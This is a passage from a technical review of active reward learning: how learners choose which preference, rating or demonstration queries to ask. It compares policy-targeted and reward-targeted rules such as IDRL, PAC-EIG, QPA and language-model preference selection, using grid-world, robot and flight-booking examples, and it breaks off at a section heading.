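Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well", because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment. This weakens one of their reasons for learning a reward function, which is that it describes what a person wants more robustly. Policies learned directly from feedback, they argue, tend to transfer poorly to other environments. But a reward function learned from ratings of the apple and the corn doesn't help the robot choose between the cherry and the pear.

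The narrow aim was deliberate. In *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a doctoral thesis that includes IDRL, Lindner (2023) argues that the purpose of reward learning is to find a good policy, not to closely approximate the true reward. On this view, reward learning is more like searching for the highest point of an unknown landscape than mapping it.

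As a remedy, the 2021 paper suggests learning a reward function that leads to good policies over a distribution of environments. Much of the method could stay the same. Lindner and colleagues show that, with a fixed list of candidate policies, their problem matches the transductive linear bandit, in which a learner takes measurements from one set to find the best item in another. Here the first set contains the questions, and the second contains the candidates' visitation frequencies. The environment affects the choice of question only through the candidates, so covering more environments would mean adding candidates from each one and comparing them only with others from the same environment.

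The paper gives no formula for this. A simple version would average the score for a question over environments E, weighted by their probabilities:

q* = argmax Σ p(E) × I(y ; G_E(π₁) − G_E(π₂) | q, D)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the most uncertain pair of candidates in E. This formula has a drawback when applied to the four foods. Suppose the robot will face the cherry and the pear with probability p, and the apple and the corn otherwise. The ratings are slightly noisy, and the learner can ask only two questions. The first rating in a pair roughly halves the variance of the difference, and the second removes nearly all that is left, so the second gives more information. The learner therefore asks about both foods in the more likely pair, which is the cherry and the pear if p is above one half and the apple and the corn if p is below.

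However, the second rating in a pair adds less than half as much reward as the first. If the learner has to choose both questions in advance, it should ask one from each pair whenever p is between 29% and 71%. With exact answers and p at 40%, this recovers 0.40 of reward on average, compared with 0.34 for asking about the apple and the corn. A learner that has to prepare for several environments should therefore weigh questions by the loss they prevent rather than by information alone.

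Work from 2026 addresses parts of this problem without extending IDRL's rule to several environments. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, describe IDRL as the closest approach to theirs, but they consider only a single environment. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can get reward labels for only a small part of it. They prove that the learned policy's regret is at most the sum of two terms. One depends only on the recorded behaviour, so labels can't change it. The other depends on how uncertain the rewards are in the states that the truly optimal policy visits.

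The learner can't identify those states, so it queries uncertain states from which the robot can reach places that currently look valuable. It also subtracts a safety margin from every uncertain reward, which steers the robot away from places it has little information about. This would help a robot that had to choose between a well-liked food and an unrated one, though it would sometimes miss a better food. It would not help with the cherry and the pear, since the person has rated neither.

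*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner vary the environment as well as the pair of trajectories it shows, but scores each question by how much information it gives about the whole reward function.

The approach closest to the proposed remedy uses demonstrations instead of ratings or comparisons. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the learner a list of environments with different dynamics, and the learner chooses where an expert should perform the task next. The method aims to keep the loss small in the worst environment on the list, so a rare environment counts as much as a common one.

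In one experiment, the learner collected 100 demonstrations from ten varied environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss was 0.14, compared with 0.20 when it took the ten environments in turn and 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. Villin and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss under any dynamics, including dynamics not on the list. One part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations. The other part comes from features of the reward that no environment on the list can reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it.

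## PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG: when learning the policy and learning the reward come apart

The IDRL experiments did not always isolate the choice between a policy-targeted and a reward-targeted rule. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) built one rule of each kind. The two rules use the same posterior and the same questions, and differ only in what the learner seeks information about.

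### Questions answered with actions

The person in this work neither compares trajectories nor rates them. The learner picks a state, and the person shows what they would do from there, either for several steps (a demonstration) or for one (an action label). Researchers call this kind of learning inverse reinforcement learning. The learner knows the dynamics and assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model, applied here to actions:

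P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum is over every action available in s. If the delivery robot's learner asks for a label in the lobby, the person compares all four rooms at once, and the lobby's own reward again cancels.

Reward-EIG (expected information gain about the reward) is the standard rule given earlier, with a state s as the question and a demonstration τ as the answer. Bajgar and colleagues recommend it when researchers are studying the reward function itself, as in research on what motivates mice in a maze.

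Action labels reveal little about rewards when one action is clearly better than the others. In one of the paper's examples, an action is worth either 5 or 7, and the only alternative is worth 1. With β = 2, the person would pick the worse action about once in 3,000 labels if the better one is worth 5, and even less often if it is worth 7. A label therefore does little to distinguish 5 from 7, so Reward-EIG gives the question a very low score. With ratings, by contrast, the robot's learner could keep asking about the workshop.

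### Regret one decision at a time

The policy-targeted rule, PAC-EIG, aims for a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy. A policy is PAC if, under the learner's posterior, there is at most a δ probability that its regret, averaged over the environment's starting states, is ε or more. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the learner is at least 90% sure that the policy's regret is less than 0.1.

Bajgar and colleagues show that seeking information about the regret itself can fail. Suppose one action returns 0. Of two others, one returns 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which, so it chooses the safe action, which returns 0. Its regret is then certain to be 50. It has nothing left to learn about the regret, so it never asks which action returns 50, though the answer would correct a definite mistake.

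PAC-EIG avoids this by comparing the agent's choice with each alternative separately. If π is the current policy, its immediate regret relative to action a in state s is

L(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}

Immediate regret is what the agent loses by one choice, assuming it acts optimally from then on. In the example, the immediate regret relative to each risky action is either 50 or 0, so the learner can ask questions to find out which.

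Immediate regret also assigns each loss to the decision that causes it. ActiveVaR, a policy-targeted rule that Brown, Cui and Niekum introduced in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), instead selects the starting state from which the current policy might plausibly lose most. Suppose an agent passes two forks, and the learner doesn't know which branch is better at either. The branches give 2 and −2 at the first fork, and 10 and −10 at the second. The possible loss is largest from the first fork, because it includes the loss at the second, so ActiveVaR selects the first. If the agent is equally likely to start at either fork and γ = 0.9, its expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right branch at the first fork reduces expected regret only to 9.5, while learning the right branch at the second reduces it to 1.

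To keep the calculation manageable, PAC-EIG sorts each immediate regret into one of three classes:

| Class | Immediate regret L(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Approximately correct | Above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε |
| Not correct | (1 − γ)ε or more |

The factor 1 − γ allows for repeated mistakes. An agent that loses less than (1 − γ)ε at every step loses less than ε in total, because later losses count for less. If E stands for the classes of all state-action pairs together, the rule is

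s* = argmax I(τ ; E | s, D)

While it can still ask questions, the learner uses a policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. It doesn't need IDRL's list of candidate policies.

PAC-EIG treats every state alike, even one that the agent will never enter. The weighted variant, νPAC-EIG, multiplies each immediate regret by the working policy's visitation frequency f(s) before sorting it into a class. The policy's total regret is exactly the sum of these weighted terms:

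Regret = Σ f(s) × max over a of L(s, a)

Suppose the learner has identified the courtyard as the best room for the delivery robot to enter from the lobby. It has not identified what the robot should do at the side entrance, where the choice depends on how the person feels about the robot driving through the lobby. If every run starts in the lobby, f is zero at the side entrance, so the weighted learner makes no more queries. The unweighted rule would still request a label at the side entrance. Reward-EIG would too, because the label gives information about the lobby's reward.

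### A bound on the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues proved that a learner using unweighted PAC-EIG needs, on average, only a limited number of questions to find a PAC policy. The proof has three steps.

First, suppose that no policy is yet PAC. The working policy then loses at least ε with probability greater than δ. A loss that large requires an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. That state may differ between plausible reward functions, but because there are |S| states, at least one must have such a regret with probability at least δ/|S|.

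Second, a label in that state is guaranteed to be informative. The working action is the one most likely to be optimal, so with |A| actions it has at least a 1/|A| chance of being the best. If it is the best, the person picks it at least as often as any other action. If another action is better by (1 − γ)ε or more, the person picks that action at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often as the working action. These cases predict different answers, so a label gives at least a fixed amount of information about which is true. The rule has a middle class because, with only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", two reward functions could fall on opposite sides of the line and still predict almost the same behaviour.

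Third, the learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the classes. Dividing this by the minimum gain per question gives the bound on the expected number of questions N:

N ≤ 4 ln 3 × |S|² |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ / [δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

For a grid of 100 cells with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion questions. In the experiment with those settings, the weighted variant needed about 50. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. Its practical use is to guarantee that the learner can't get stuck.

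Some earlier rules get stuck. One rule from 2023 selects starting states from which the person's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a small grid containing a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action in the jail is equally good, so the person's choice there is completely unpredictable, and the rule chose the jail every time. With PAC-EIG or Reward-EIG, the learner found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. This grid had only three unknown rewards, so learning the reward and learning the policy required much the same questions.

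The bound assumes finite state and action sets, known and fixed dynamics, and a person whose answers follow the Boltzmann model with a known β. It also assumes that the learner can ask about any state and that its prior is a fair description of the rewards it might face. If the person is less reliable than the assumed β implies, the learner will treat each answer as stronger evidence than it is, and the guarantee no longer applies.

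Starting states matter less than the definition of PAC suggests. The first step of the proof limits the loss from the worst start, and the average loss over the training starts cannot be larger. The same argument and bound would therefore cover a policy whose regret must stay below ε from every state at once. Bajgar and colleagues accordingly describe unweighted PAC-EIG as useful when a policy has to be robust to the choice of starting state. In this report's terms, its target set is one environment with every possible start, while the weighted variant's target set contains only the training starts. Neither set includes a change of dynamics, which would alter Q*.

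### Two starting states against sixty-four

The main experiments used grids in which every cell had its own random reward. The simulated agent could stay put or move in four directions, and one action in ten was replaced by a random one. A program that knew the rewards stood in for the person. Bajgar and colleagues ran each experiment on 16 random instances.

| | Two possible starts | Uniform starts |
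|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10×10 | 8×8 |
| Possible starting cells | 2 | 64 |
| β of the simulated person | 4 (close to optimal) | 2 (fairly noisy) |
| Lowest regret | νPAC-EIG | PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR about level |

With two possible starts, the learner using νPAC-EIG reached zero true regret after about 50 action labels, and by then its policy was also PAC with ε = δ = 0.1. Fifty labels can cover at most half of the 100 cells, so the learner had an optimal policy without labels for the others. Learners using Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret, although ActiveVaR roughly matched Reward-EIG at reducing uncertainty about the rewards.

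Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR on this grid. Aiming at the policy was therefore not enough to save questions. The saving came from ignoring decisions that the agent would rarely or never face from its two starts. This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, since the grids, the simulated person and the learner were the same and only the weighting changed. (When Bajgar and colleagues first published the result in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, they called the winning rule simply PAC-EIG. A revised version of the paper identifies it as the weighted variant.)

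When the starting state was chosen uniformly at random, the policy-targeted and reward-targeted rules did about equally well at learning both the policy and the reward, whether the person gave single labels or demonstrations of up to five steps. An agent that may start anywhere has to know what to do everywhere, so the policy-targeted rule can skip few questions. The form of the answers probably also contributed, because a label is most informative about the reward where several actions look about equally good, and the learner is often unsure what the agent should do in those places.

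The results fit the idea that policy-targeted questions save effort when the target set is narrow and lose this advantage as it widens, but the two experiments differ in more than the number of starts. The second grid was smaller and its simulated person made more mistakes, and either difference could have narrowed the gap between the rules. For instance, noisy answers might force every learner to use most of its labels on repeated questions.

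The experiments also don't show how useful the skipped questions would have been later. Bajgar and colleagues measured regret only from the starting states the learner had been trained for. In the two-start grid, for example, they did not test the agent from a third cell.

A larger follow-up, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), introduces a faster way to compute the posterior and tests it on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. Both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did much better than random questions. However, the experiment did not include PAC-EIG or a change of starting states, and the learner chose its questions from 100 states that the expert had already visited.

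### A test with new starting states

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020), a set of simple diagnostic tasks, includes a small version of the missing test. In this task, the agent goes left or right twice and ends at one of four leaves. The expert starts at the root and always heads for the best leaf, which is on the right-hand side. The learner's agent then has to start on the left, where one leaf is worth 1 and the other −1. Methods that learned from the expert's demonstrations failed, and some did worse than chance because the demonstrations only showed the expert going right. A method that learned from comparisons succeeded because the comparisons could include trajectories from the agent's own starting point.

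None of those methods chose where to request a demonstration. A learner using νPAC-EIG could choose, but if its training runs all started at the root, it would stop asking once it knew the way to the best leaf. With unweighted PAC-EIG, it would then request a label on the left, where one reliable answer would be enough to determine the choice.

The full experiment would keep the grid size and β fixed and vary only the number of training starts, say 2, 10 and 100 on a 10×10 grid. Separate learners would choose questions using νPAC-EIG, PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG or random selection. After every ten labels, the experimenter would measure each policy's regret from its training starts and, if those didn't cover the whole grid, from other cells too. Testing a new start would not require replanning, because the policy already specifies an action in every state. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse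 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by members of the same group, already defines a separate "target setup" for judging the agent, so the framework would need little change.

A second round could change the dynamics and let each learner plan again from its posterior. Villin and colleagues test their learned rewards in a similar way, counting the starting distribution as part of the dynamics.

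If the weighted learner needs fewer questions because it doesn't learn what to do in distant cells, its regret from those cells should still be high when its regret from the two training starts reaches zero, and the unweighted learner should do better there. But routes from different parts of a grid often converge on the same few rewarding cells, so labels collected for two starts might also help from many others. The experimenter should also count how many extra labels each learner needs after the change to bring its regret back down, since a learner that needs only two or three lost little by not learning those decisions earlier.

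## Asking only about the current policy's behaviour: neural reward models and language models

In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, the learner could calculate how often its policy would reach each state. A simulated robot with many joints has far too many states for that, so researchers represent its reward function with a neural network. A simple substitute for calculating those frequencies is to ask only about the robot's recent behaviour.

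### Questions from the latest runs

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain why elaborate rules for choosing comparisons often do little better than random selection. A learner normally picks its questions from a store of past behaviour, much of which the current policy no longer produces. Answers about that old behaviour may make the reward model more accurate overall, but they do little to improve the current policy. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

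They support the idea with an error bound. Let ε be the average error in the learned reward, and α the average error in computing Q-values from it, both weighted by how often the current policy visits each state-action pair. The computed Q-values then differ from the true ones, on the same weighted average, by at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

The proof requires long-run visit frequencies without discounting because it assumes that one more step leaves them unchanged. Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not affect the bound. The bound gives no guarantee for any other policy, including one the robot might need if conditions change in deployment.

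Their method, QPA, makes a small change to the existing algorithm PEBBLE. PEBBLE stores 100 trajectories, trains three reward networks, and asks about the pairs of short clips from those trajectories on which the networks disagree most. QPA keeps only the 10 most recent trajectories in most tasks and picks pairs from them at random. It also draws half of the policy's training data from recent behaviour and cuts each labelled pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs.

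Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six movement tasks and three in which a robot arm opens or unlocks something. A program that knew the true reward answered the preference questions. The table gives average returns for four of the movement tasks. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also learns from unlabelled clips, and the last column gives returns for a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
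|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah running | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

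With 60 comparisons, QPA did better at walking than PEBBLE did with 150. In four-legged running, QPA with 600 comparisons roughly matched PEBBLE with 1,000. QPA's advantage was small in the robot-arm tasks, where results varied widely over the five runs.

QPA changes three things at once, so the table doesn't show the effect of the choice of questions alone. In a separate test on three movement tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only how PEBBLE's questions were chosen, and its performance still improved considerably. They also tried taking 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from the whole store, hoping to find better behaviour, but performance fell.

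This target is narrower than IDRL's, because IDRL compares several policies that might be best, including ones the robot isn't following. If the delivery robot's last ten runs all went through the hall, comparisons between those runs could not show that the courtyard is better. QPA relies on the robot's random exploration to bring new behaviour into the questions. When Hu and colleagues removed the part of the training method that encourages exploration, performance got worse.

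On the four-legged tasks, a robot trained with QPA at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled once the questions stopped. All the tests used the training environment, so they do not show how the robot would cope if conditions changed after deployment.

### Which states to label on a fixed budget

Recent behaviour is only one guide to which rewards are worth knowing. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, look for the best possible set of questions. Their learner has recorded behaviour without rewards and can have the rewards labelled at only B states. The problem is to find

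S* = argmax J(π_S), over all sets S of B states

Here π_S is the policy the agent learns when only the states in S have labels, and J is its expected return under the true reward. The agent usually treats every missing reward as zero.

There are more than 100 trillion ways to choose 25 states out of 50, and trying them all at 2,000 trials a minute would take over 100,000 years. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the state that raises the return most, needs only 950 trials in the same case. It came close to the best possible result in the small test environments. But each trial requires someone to score a complete policy under the true reward, and a learner with a tight budget may not have that option.

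Chaudhari and colleagues therefore also tested rules that need no trials. The learner can favour states that are common in the recorded data, pick states uniformly, or begin with common states and shift towards those that lead to high-value ones. It can also use the current policy's visits in place of the recorded ones, which resembles Hu and colleagues' idea.

No rule for choosing which states to label was best in every task. In a cliff-walking task with 30% of states labelled, choosing states according to the current policy's visits gave a return of −93, compared with −462 for visits in the recorded data and −1,275 for uniform choice. In a building with two rooms, uniform choice was best, because the other rules tended to miss the rarely visited states that connect the rooms. With 50% of states labelled, uniform choice scored 0.7 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.2 for the current policy's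 visits.

A few well-chosen labels can be nearly enough, but it is hard to know in advance which ones they are. In a branching environment called Tree, the best 10% of labels gave a return of 17.1, close to the 17.7 from the best 30%. The best trial-free rule reached only 8.0 with 10% of the labels.

These best sets contained states along good routes, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and penalty states it might otherwise enter. They left out most other states, where treating the reward as zero did no harm.

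That zero can matter after conditions change. In the example of the delivery robot with the faulty courtyard door, the courtyard is worth 5 and the hall 2. If the robot treats the unlabelled workshop as worth 0, it calculates an expected value of 2.25 for trying the courtyard and 1.8 for the hall, so it tries the courtyard. If the workshop is actually worth −3, the expected value of trying the courtyard is only 0.9, half the hall's. The safety margin in Zhang and colleagues' later method could prevent this mistake.

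Chaudhari and colleagues did test one kind of change, using data that other policies had collected. The best sets of states still worked well on this data, because the learning method depends more on whether a state appears in the data than on how often. The dynamics and the available options stayed the same.

### Information gain for a neural reward model

Other researchers still aim their questions at the reward function itself. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the standard reward-targeted rule, which for a network with weights θ can be written

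I(y ; θ | q, D) = H(y | q, D) − E[H(y | q, θ)]

The first term measures how uncertain the answer is overall, and the second measures how uncertain it would remain if the weights were known. Suppose two networks are equally plausible. If one gives a 90% chance that the person prefers clip A and the other gives 10%, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about the weights on average. If both give 50%, it provides none, because either answer would fit both networks equally well.

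To use this formula, the learner needs many plausible networks, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik let the weights vary only along 200 directions, which they find from a short initial training run. After each answer, they update a normal distribution over those directions without retraining on earlier answers. They can then draw any number of networks from this distribution.

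In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four rival methods and ran about five times faster than training five separate networks. But robots trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well.

That tie is weak evidence that a better reward model makes no difference. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that in many standard tasks for learning from recorded behaviour, replacing every reward with zero or a constant produced policies about as good as the true rewards did. Zhou and Biyik took their tasks from the same family of benchmarks.

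Shin and colleagues also give an example in which questions about old behaviour gave the learner what it needed. Their recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. A person compared short clips from these recordings, preferring counter-clockwise movement, and the robot learned to circle the maze indefinitely, although no recording contained a complete circuit. A rule limiting questions to the current policy's recent runs would have excluded these recordings.

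### Choosing comparisons for language models

In the usual setting for a language model, the prompt is the starting state, the complete answer is the action, and the model is the policy. People compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. Alternatively, they skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). A deployment shift here is mainly a change in the mix of prompts.

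One group of selection rules favours the current model's own answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have the model write 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 variants predicts which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the learner asks about the pair on which the variants disagree most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, it would ask for a comparison of "positive" with "Neutral" and skip the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

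With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched one that used 200,000 comparisons of answers from the original model. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and part came from choosing which pairs to compare. The scoring formula is reward-targeted, but the candidates all come from the current policy, so the questions are mostly about answers that policy is likely to write.

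Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, got less favourable results. They compared active selection with random selection from the same pool of the current model's answers, using DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave no consistent gain and took about 20 times as long per update. Its clearest benefit was with one small model, Gemma-2B, where it prevented occasional collapses in general ability.

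The difference in selection rules may explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues' learner picks prompts on which the model's answers are unpredictable, then picks pairs of answers with a large gap in the reward implied by the model. Neither step measures how unsure the learner is about that gap. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) had found that a rule of this kind did worse than random selection on one model, and suggested that later in training the model often already ranks pairs with a large gap correctly. Its own rule picks pairs that would change the model's weights in directions that earlier comparisons have not covered, and this generally led to better answers than random selection.

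A second group of rules tries to cover the space of prompts and answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe each answer by a list of features φ, taken from the last hidden layer of the reward model. For a batch of comparisons they compute

F = Σ p(1 − p) (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer. They pick the batch that makes the determinant of F as large as possible. A comparison adds most when the outcome is in doubt and the answers differ in ways that the rest of the batch has not covered. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts made the method more efficient.

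Shen and colleagues considered another classical rule, G-optimality, which minimises uncertainty about a chosen set of new answers. They preferred their own rule partly because it doesn't require choosing that set. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) instead defines an evaluation distribution over prompts. It also warns that when a language model answers in place of a person, its errors may balance out over ordinary comparisons but not over the ones a learner selects.

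Some methods combine variety among the prompts with uncertainty about the reward. BAL-PM (2024) does this by adding a term for variety to a measure of uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports that BAL-PM needs 33% to 68% fewer labels.

### When the model moves away from its reward model

The argument for asking about current answers is stronger for language models than for the delivery robot, because training changes what the model writes. A reward model fitted to one policy's answers may soon have to score very different ones.

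Suppose a person's liking for an answer of L hundred words is 6L − L², which is highest at 300 words. The model currently writes between 100 and 200 words, and in that range the person always prefers the longer answer. A reward model that fits a straight line through the two ends of the range learns 3L + 2. The language model is then trained to maximise this reward and starts writing 600-word answers. The reward model scores them 20, but the person's liking for them is 0, lower than for anything the model wrote before. Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

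Advocates of online questioning reply that the learner can ask again. If the person now compares a 600-word answer with a 200-word one, they will choose the shorter, and a reward model that can represent a curve will start to correct itself. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for collecting comparisons of newly generated answers because a fixed set covers only part of what the model may later write. Asghari and colleagues' results support the advocates' reply, since their language model improved much faster when the comparisons used its latest answers than when they all used the original model's answers.

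New questions do not always prevent training from failing. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods collapsed after a while even though comparisons kept arriving. To prevent this, they had to change how the language model learned from its rewards. The answers also have to be right, because asking a mistaken judge more questions reinforces the mistake. When Oh and colleagues used a weak automatic judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

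The reply also depends on people still being available to answer questions. Once the questions stop, further training can again lead the model to produce answers unlike those people have compared. If the mix of prompts changes after deployment, repeated questions about the old mix may not have covered what people want from answers to the new prompts.

### Comparisons reused for other models and prompts

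Questions chosen for one model may work poorly for another. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then gave both the same three sets of comparisons. The set that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran a larger test using answers from 30 language models other than the one being trained. They had another model judge selected pairs of answers, then used the results to train an 8-billion-parameter language model and a reward model. The table shows the improvement in each. The language model's score is an average over tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general quality, and the reward model's score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

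| How the learner chose each pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that might each be best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Strong answer and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

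DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to keep regret low, so they are the closest to policy-targeted rules. They produced worse reward models than InfoMax, which selects comparisons only by uncertainty, and did not produce clearly better language models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that DTS and MaxMinLCB often pair two strong answers, which gives the model being trained little to learn from. Low regret while asking questions is therefore a poor guide to which comparisons will be useful for training.

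DeltaQwen, which always compares answers from the same two models, produced the best language model in the table but by far the worst reward model. The language model's advantage disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two other training methods. They attribute both weaknesses to the narrow range of DeltaQwen's comparisons.

These benchmarks contain prompts unlike many of those in training, but the experiment did not vary the mix of prompts to measure the effect of a shift. *CoAct* (2026) tests selection rules on unfamiliar problems after training on mathematics or web-based questions. It compares its own method with random selection and with rules based on the model's uncertainty or confidence, but not with any rule designed to cover the space of prompts.

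No study appears to compare questions about the current model's answers with questions spread over the whole prompt space and then measure the loss under each after a deployment shift.

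## The red-eye flight: asking about options the trained agent would reject

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ran earlier, simpler experiments that did measure how well broad questions prepare an agent for new conditions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, they let a learner ask questions in one environment and then measured its regret in 100 others. The learner often asks a person to compare two options that are both worse than the one the agent would choose, because such comparisons can reveal preferences that the best option does not.

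### Alice's reward function

In the paper's example, a traveller named Alice is setting up an agent to buy her flights. She likes low fares, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She writes the reward function by trial and error, looking at which flight the agent picks from a training list and correcting whatever seems wrong.

Alice's first version penalises only the fare, and the agent picks a $6 flight. She sees that a $7 flight is nonstop and would suit her better, so she adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The agent now picks the $7 flight, which is the best on the list. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about red-eyes. Nothing in the agent's behaviour reminds her, because it never picks a red-eye when it shouldn't.

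The three flights below fit all the choices in the example. Each cost is the fare plus any penalties, so the lowest is best.

| Flight | Stops | Red-eye | Cost, first version | Cost, final version | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | 8 | 13 | 13 |

The final version puts the $6 and $8 flights in the wrong order, but this does no harm while the $7 flight is available. If Alice's true red-eye penalty is p, the $6, $7 and $8 flights cost her 11 + p, 7 + p and 13 respectively, so the $7 flight is best for any p below 6. A policy-targeted learner that had established that p is below 6 would have no reason to ask for its exact value.

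The omission hurts Alice when the list changes. Suppose the agent must choose between a nonstop red-eye at $10 and a nonstop day flight at $11. It buys the red-eye, whose true cost is $13, so Alice is $2 worse off than with the day flight.

Alice's method is normal practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent to find food and water on a small grid, and 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal behaviour was far from what they intended.

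### What a designed reward is evidence of

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat a reward function like Alice's as evidence about what she wants, and only for the environment she designed it in. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in training:

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β G(π̃))

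Here r̃ is the reward function the designer wrote, π̃ is the policy the agent follows in training when it is given r̃, and G is that policy's return under the true reward r. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over r from r̃. If another reward function would have produced the same training behaviour as r̃, the evidence supports both equally, even though the designer wrote r̃.

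The formula requires a model of the policy the designer was watching. Such a model may be difficult to obtain in practice, because 68% of the experts studied by Booth and colleagues had tuned the reward function to a particular learning algorithm or its settings.

Suppose that Alice makes no mistakes and that the learner already knows how she feels about fares and layovers. At first, the learner considers every value of p from −9 to 9 equally likely, where a negative value means that she likes red-eyes. Her final version shows only that p is below 6. The remaining values average −1.5, so the learner's best guess is that Alice slightly prefers flying at night.

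An agent can respond to this uncertainty by acting cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a cautious agent in Lavaland, a grid with a target, dirt and grass. The designer's training map had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test map. An agent that took the designed reward literally often went through the lava. The cautious agent drew several reward functions from its posterior and planned for the worst of them, and it reliably avoided the lava in the simpler versions of the task.

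However, planning for the worst case also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. In Alice's case, the agent would plan as if p were 6 and pay up to $6 to avoid a red-eye, twice what she would pay.

The result can also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to write the reward. If the reward function gave day flights a bonus of p instead of giving red-eyes a penalty, the worst case would be p = −9. The cautious agent would then take the red-eye unless the day flight was at least $9 cheaper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by measuring rewards against a reference point, such as typical behaviour in training. They expected the real solution to be asking the designer further questions.

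### Comparing the second-best options

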